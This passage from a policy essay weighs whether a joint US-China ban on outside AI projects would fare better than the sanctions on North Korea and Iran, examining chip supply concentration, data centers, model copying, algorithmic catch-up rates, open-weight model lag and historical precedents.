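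## Where the comparison with AI projects fails

The sanctions on North Korea and Iran covered coal, oil, weapons and centrifuge parts, while a joint ban on outside AI projects would cover chips, data centers and software. Some differences would make joint suppression easier than one would expect from the sanctions record, above all that few companies can make advanced chips. Others would make it harder, especially that trained models are easy to copy and small projects can catch up quickly.

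### Few chipmakers

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip, whereas dozens of countries mine coal or pump oil, and many companies make the valves and special steel that North Korea and Iran bought through front companies. The figures below come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain. Its concentration index appears to be the usual sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000.

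| Step | Main suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | About 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 4,174 |
| Making the most advanced processors | Factories in Taiwan, 92% | Not given |
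| Finished AI accelerators | One company, about 86% | Not given |

Inspectors would have fewer than 20 chip factories to watch, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Iran built an enrichment plant near Qum in secret, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges that a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex for anyone to build secretly today.

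A concentrated supply would not by itself guarantee enforcement. North Korea also depended on one main supplier of crude oil, China, which never stopped selling. Chips differ because their key suppliers are in the United States or in places that rely on it for security. Washington could therefore cut off most outside projects from new chips even if Beijing did little. But relying on these suppliers also ties the ban to the dispute over Taiwan, where a crisis could stop both the chip supply and cooperation between Washington and Beijing.

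The advantage is smaller for chips that buyers already own. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, describes these as much harder to track than new production. But chips wear out or become obsolete, and Scher and colleagues estimate that they stay useful for only a few years.

China is also building up its own supply of AI chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, against Nvidia's 678,000, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in the Russian news report *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li 2026) describes the wider shift to Chinese suppliers. But counting chips exaggerates China's position because Huawei's are weaker. The Russian site ServerNews cites an estimate that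 all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle to making more.

If China overcomes that shortage, its chips could play the part that its crude oil played in North Korea, and a ban would depend much more on Beijing. Scher and colleagues worry more about chip factories than chip sales because a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry, and then leave with years of production ahead of it.

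### Visible buildings

Large data centers are easier to find than smugglers' barges because they stay in one place and need a great deal of power and cooling. They also have few owners. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the AI computing power it could track at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Inspectors could cover most of the known AI computing power by dealing with these five American companies.

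This makes a ban on the largest projects easier to enforce than the coal ban. But a satellite photograph does not show what a data center is computing, just as it seldom shows what a ship is carrying. Developers can also spread a training run across several sites, and *Mechanisms to Verify* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on building inspections. Smaller projects would be harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that a project that needed fewer chips could more easily acquire enough outside the agreement, though it finds no cluster size at which tracking stops working altogether.

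### Enforcers with AI industries of their own

The permanent members kept their own nuclear weapons while they sanctioned North Korea and Iran. Under a joint ban on AI projects, the United States and China would have to either halt their own leading projects or continue them while stopping everyone else's. Either choice would make suppression harder. Halting would require them to give up far more than the sanctions did. If they continued, other countries could reasonably see the ban as a way to protect a duopoly, and would have less reason to help enforce it.

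Companies would also lobby against joint suppression of AI projects. *The Closing Window* lists AI companies' influence as one way governments could lose the power to restrain AI, though it describes this loss as reversible. It adds that many of the other ways would make international inspections politically harder, so states would be more likely to refuse them.

Commercial interests were much weaker in the sanctions cases. American companies sold almost nothing to North Korea and little to Iran, but China was still a large market for Nvidia in early 2026, even after the company's shipments there had fallen 44 percent in a year. Nvidia's chief executive has repeatedly criticized the export limits. Unlike a bomb program, which only costs money, outside AI projects would also pay for themselves if customers bought their services. But Lisa Martin's work on sanctions suggests that if Washington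 did give up the Chinese market, other governments would at least have better reason to believe it was serious.

An outside project might also belong to an ally or a private company. A domestic company is easier to suppress than North Korea was, because its own government can inspect it, fine it or arrest its managers without other countries' agreement. A project backed by an allied government would be harder to suppress. If South Korea or the Netherlands backed one, Washington would have to punish a country whose factories it needs for the chip controls.

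### Copying a model

A coal smuggler has to send a ship for every cargo, and each voyage is a new chance to catch him. But a trained model is a file, so anyone who has it can easily copy it. After an open-weight release, no government can collect all the copies. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes such a release of a dangerous model as a persistent and irreversible risk.

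North Korea's engineers also kept their knowledge under sanctions, but they still needed fissile material to build a bomb. Someone who has downloaded a model needs only a computer that can run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per attack.

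Copying therefore makes suppression much harder, and the nuclear record has few parallels to it. But a copy only gives its owner the abilities the model already has. To go far beyond them, a project would probably need to train the model further, which requires chips.

### No equivalent of a nuclear test

Foreign seismometers record a nuclear test within minutes. The Security Council took 82 days to respond to North Korea's fifth test, but nobody disputed that the test had happened. On Iran, the Council could rely on the IAEA's measurements of enriched uranium. AI abilities, by contrast, improve gradually, and no instrument detects when a model becomes dangerous.

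*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), one of the more careful attempts to measure the change, combines 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale for 179 models. In simulated data, the scale usually revealed a sudden doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But when the simulated progress was steady, the method still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and the paper advises against treating such a signal as proof. A government that wanted to protect a partner could dismiss this signal far more easily than the earthquake caused by a nuclear test.

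The lack of a threshold makes it harder for states to start acting jointly against AI projects. A limit on training compute would provide a numerical threshold, but it would become less effective as better methods allowed developers to train equally capable models with less compute.

### How fast a restricted project could catch up

Suppose the coalition holds a project to one tenth of the training compute that some capability needs today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will be 1/*r*^t of today's amount after *t* years. The project catches up when *r*^t = 10, so

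t = ln 10 / ln r

Researchers have estimated *r* in several ways:

- Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year.
- Ho, Denain and colleagues measured how much capability extra compute bought in three families of LLaMA models from the American company Meta. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods and data, and arrived at about 6 times a year.
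- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article, offers its author's best guess of about 10 times a year, including the training that follows a model's main run.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute. The median rate was 16 times a year, and an average that used the author's own weights was 60. The author expected about 20 for the following year.

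The table shows the formula's result for each estimate. The last column uses each source's own range, which is a 95 percent interval for the 2024 study, the spread of results for the 2025 study, and an 80 percent interval for each of the two forecasts.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Catch-up time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.4 to 3.9 years |
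| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1.3 years | 0.6 years to never |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1.0 year | 0.6 to 3.3 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 0.8 years | Not given |
| MIRI, author's forecast | 20 times | 0.8 years | 0.4 to 3.3 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 0.6 years | Not given |

No single row deserves much weight. Companies seldom publish how much compute they used, so researchers often work with a handful of uncertain data points. Developers may also train their models specifically to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. The Epoch AI article cites Parker Whitfill's argument that progress might be as much as nine times slower than a paper by the article's author had estimated.

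Better or worse enforcement would change these times less than one might expect. At the threefold rate, the project would catch up in 2.1 years. If the coalition held it to one hundredth of the compute needed, that time would only double, to 4.2 years. If smugglers doubled the project's compute every year, the time would fall to 1.3 years. If a fifth of its chips failed each year and it could not replace them, the time would rise to 2.6 years.

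A project with little compute might also benefit less from new methods. In very small training runs of 10^15 operations, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total gain of only about 8 times from modern methods over an older type of network. According to the Epoch AI article, extrapolating the results to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, or 2.23 times a year. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a frontier developer's compute would need 2.9 years to make up the difference. But the larger gain is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which stopped at 10^18 operations. Such a project could still carry out very large runs, so the smaller gains at low compute might not slow it much.

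The formula also assumes that new methods reach the project. A coalition that stopped its own research and kept existing methods secret could slow *r*, which would help more than seizing a few extra chips. But researchers can still learn from papers and models that are already public. In distillation, for example, developers train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train.

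Most of these times are short compared with how long the Security Council takes to act. The Council took 17 months to move from its first restriction on North Korean coal to a full ban. If the compute needed for an AI project fell sixfold a year, a project limited to a tenth of that compute would have enough in about 15 months. If it fell 16-fold a year, it would drop by almost half in the 82 days the Council spent on one resolution.

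### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models are a rough check on these calculations because they show how soon people outside the leading companies get similar abilities. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had matched a level that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

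The lag in hacking skills seems to be longer. Barry bases the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on GLM-5.3. AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

The general estimates of the gap may be too short. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public benchmarks with those on tests whose questions are private, and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would raise Epoch AI's estimate of four months to nearly eight. Raschka points out that companies may also have had stronger models in private before they released them.

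Even eight months is shorter than most of the catch-up times in the table. Open-weight developers are not under a joint ban, so they can buy or rent more chips and learn from the leading models. According to ServerNews, a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that the United States had about 16 times as much training compute as China but that Chinese models were only about 6.5 months behind. If software progress alone had closed that gap, the compute needed would have had to fall by a factor of about 170 a year, far faster than any of the central estimates. The institute attributes much of the catch-up to distillation. A country's total compute is also a poor guide to how much went into any one model.

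One pair of models resembles the worked example more closely. On Epoch AI's capability index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which had been released less than six months earlier, scored 150. The margins of error overlap. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, though Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

Restricting chips still seems to have some effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu allegedly delayed its releases after Washington made it harder to rent chips elsewhere in Asia. The article suggests that this, together with stronger defenses against distillation, could widen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months. That delay would be useful but far short of suppression.

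As long as developers keep releasing strong open-weight models, an outside project can get last year's abilities without training its own model. A joint ban would have to stop those releases first. The US and China might find this easier than enforcing sanctions abroad, because the developers of the leading open-weight models are in their own countries.

### Whether shared danger would hold the powers together

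Supporters of a joint ban can reply that the sanctions failed because the danger was so unequal. North Korean missiles threatened Seoul, Tokyo and eventually Los Angeles, but Russia could buy North Korean shells without expecting North Korea to attack it. If an outside project lost control of a very capable AI, or helped someone make a new pathogen, people in the country backing the project could die too. Under the decision rule used earlier, this makes prevention more valuable to every power. Shutting down a data center would also seldom risk the collapse of a neighbouring state, whereas fear of such a collapse was one of China's main reasons for limiting pressure on North Korea.

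In 2017, fear of a war in Korea helped unite the powers despite their other quarrels, which gives this argument some support. But that fear faded once North Korea paused its tests, even though it kept its missiles. A shared fear of AI would have to last much longer, perhaps through years in which nothing went visibly wrong.

Governments would also have to agree on how likely a disaster is. Everyone knew what nuclear bombs could do because two of them had destroyed cities, but nobody has seen an AI cause destruction on that scale. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 has a tenth as much reason to act as one that puts it at 1 in 10, even if both would suffer equally. The more optimistic government might protect a partner's project because it sincerely believes the risk is low.

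Fear can also divide the powers. If the United States feared a Chinese breakthrough more than an accident in an allied laboratory, it might quietly help the ally's project in case China cheated, and China could do the same for its own partners.

The argument is strongest for accidents and pathogens that would spread to every country, and weak for AI that gives its owner better weapons or hacking tools, because a patron can expect those to be used against someone else. Russia accepted improvements in North Korean missiles for much the same reason. One project could produce both kinds of danger, so its patron might focus on the military advantage and underestimate the risk of an accident.

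### What two famous cases can show

More fundamentally, two cases prove little. North Korea and Iran are famous because the disputes over them lasted so long. If great powers stop a project quickly, it may never become well known, so a study of famous cases will tend to miss the successes.

Two cases are a weak sample. Even if joint suppression broke down in only 22 percent of all cases, two cases picked at random would both break down about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). North Korea and Iran are weaker evidence than that, because nobody picked them at random and they are not independent. The same five governments dealt with both in the same years, and Russia's war in Ukraine affected both. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's 56 episodes are a larger sample, but its success rates measure what sanctions did to their targets, and the researchers did not set out to measure how long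 the great powers stayed united.

The objection that two cases are too few weakens predictions that a joint AI ban would probably fail more than it weakens findings about how a rule works. For example, one veto can end a panel whose mandate needs renewal, and this is true however many cases researchers study.

Several other precedents match particular features of an AI ban better:

- **Rival suppliers:** The United States and the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test, to limit exports that could help other countries build a bomb.
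- **Profitable technology:** Through CoCom, a committee that lasted until 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and machine tools to the Soviet bloc, although some of their companies wanted the business.
- **Allied projects:** In the 1970s and 1980s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up secret work on nuclear weapons.
- **Shared harm and few producers:** The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside the agreement.
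- **Research that is easy to hide:** The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran a huge weapons program.
- **Rivals stopping an outsider:** In 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test, and Western pressure led South Africa to call it off.

South Africa is the closest match for jointly suppressing an outside project, and the result was mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated within weeks, at the height of their nuclear competition, and South Africa's planned nuclear test did not take place. South Africa then secretly built six bombs and gave them up only when its own government decided to.
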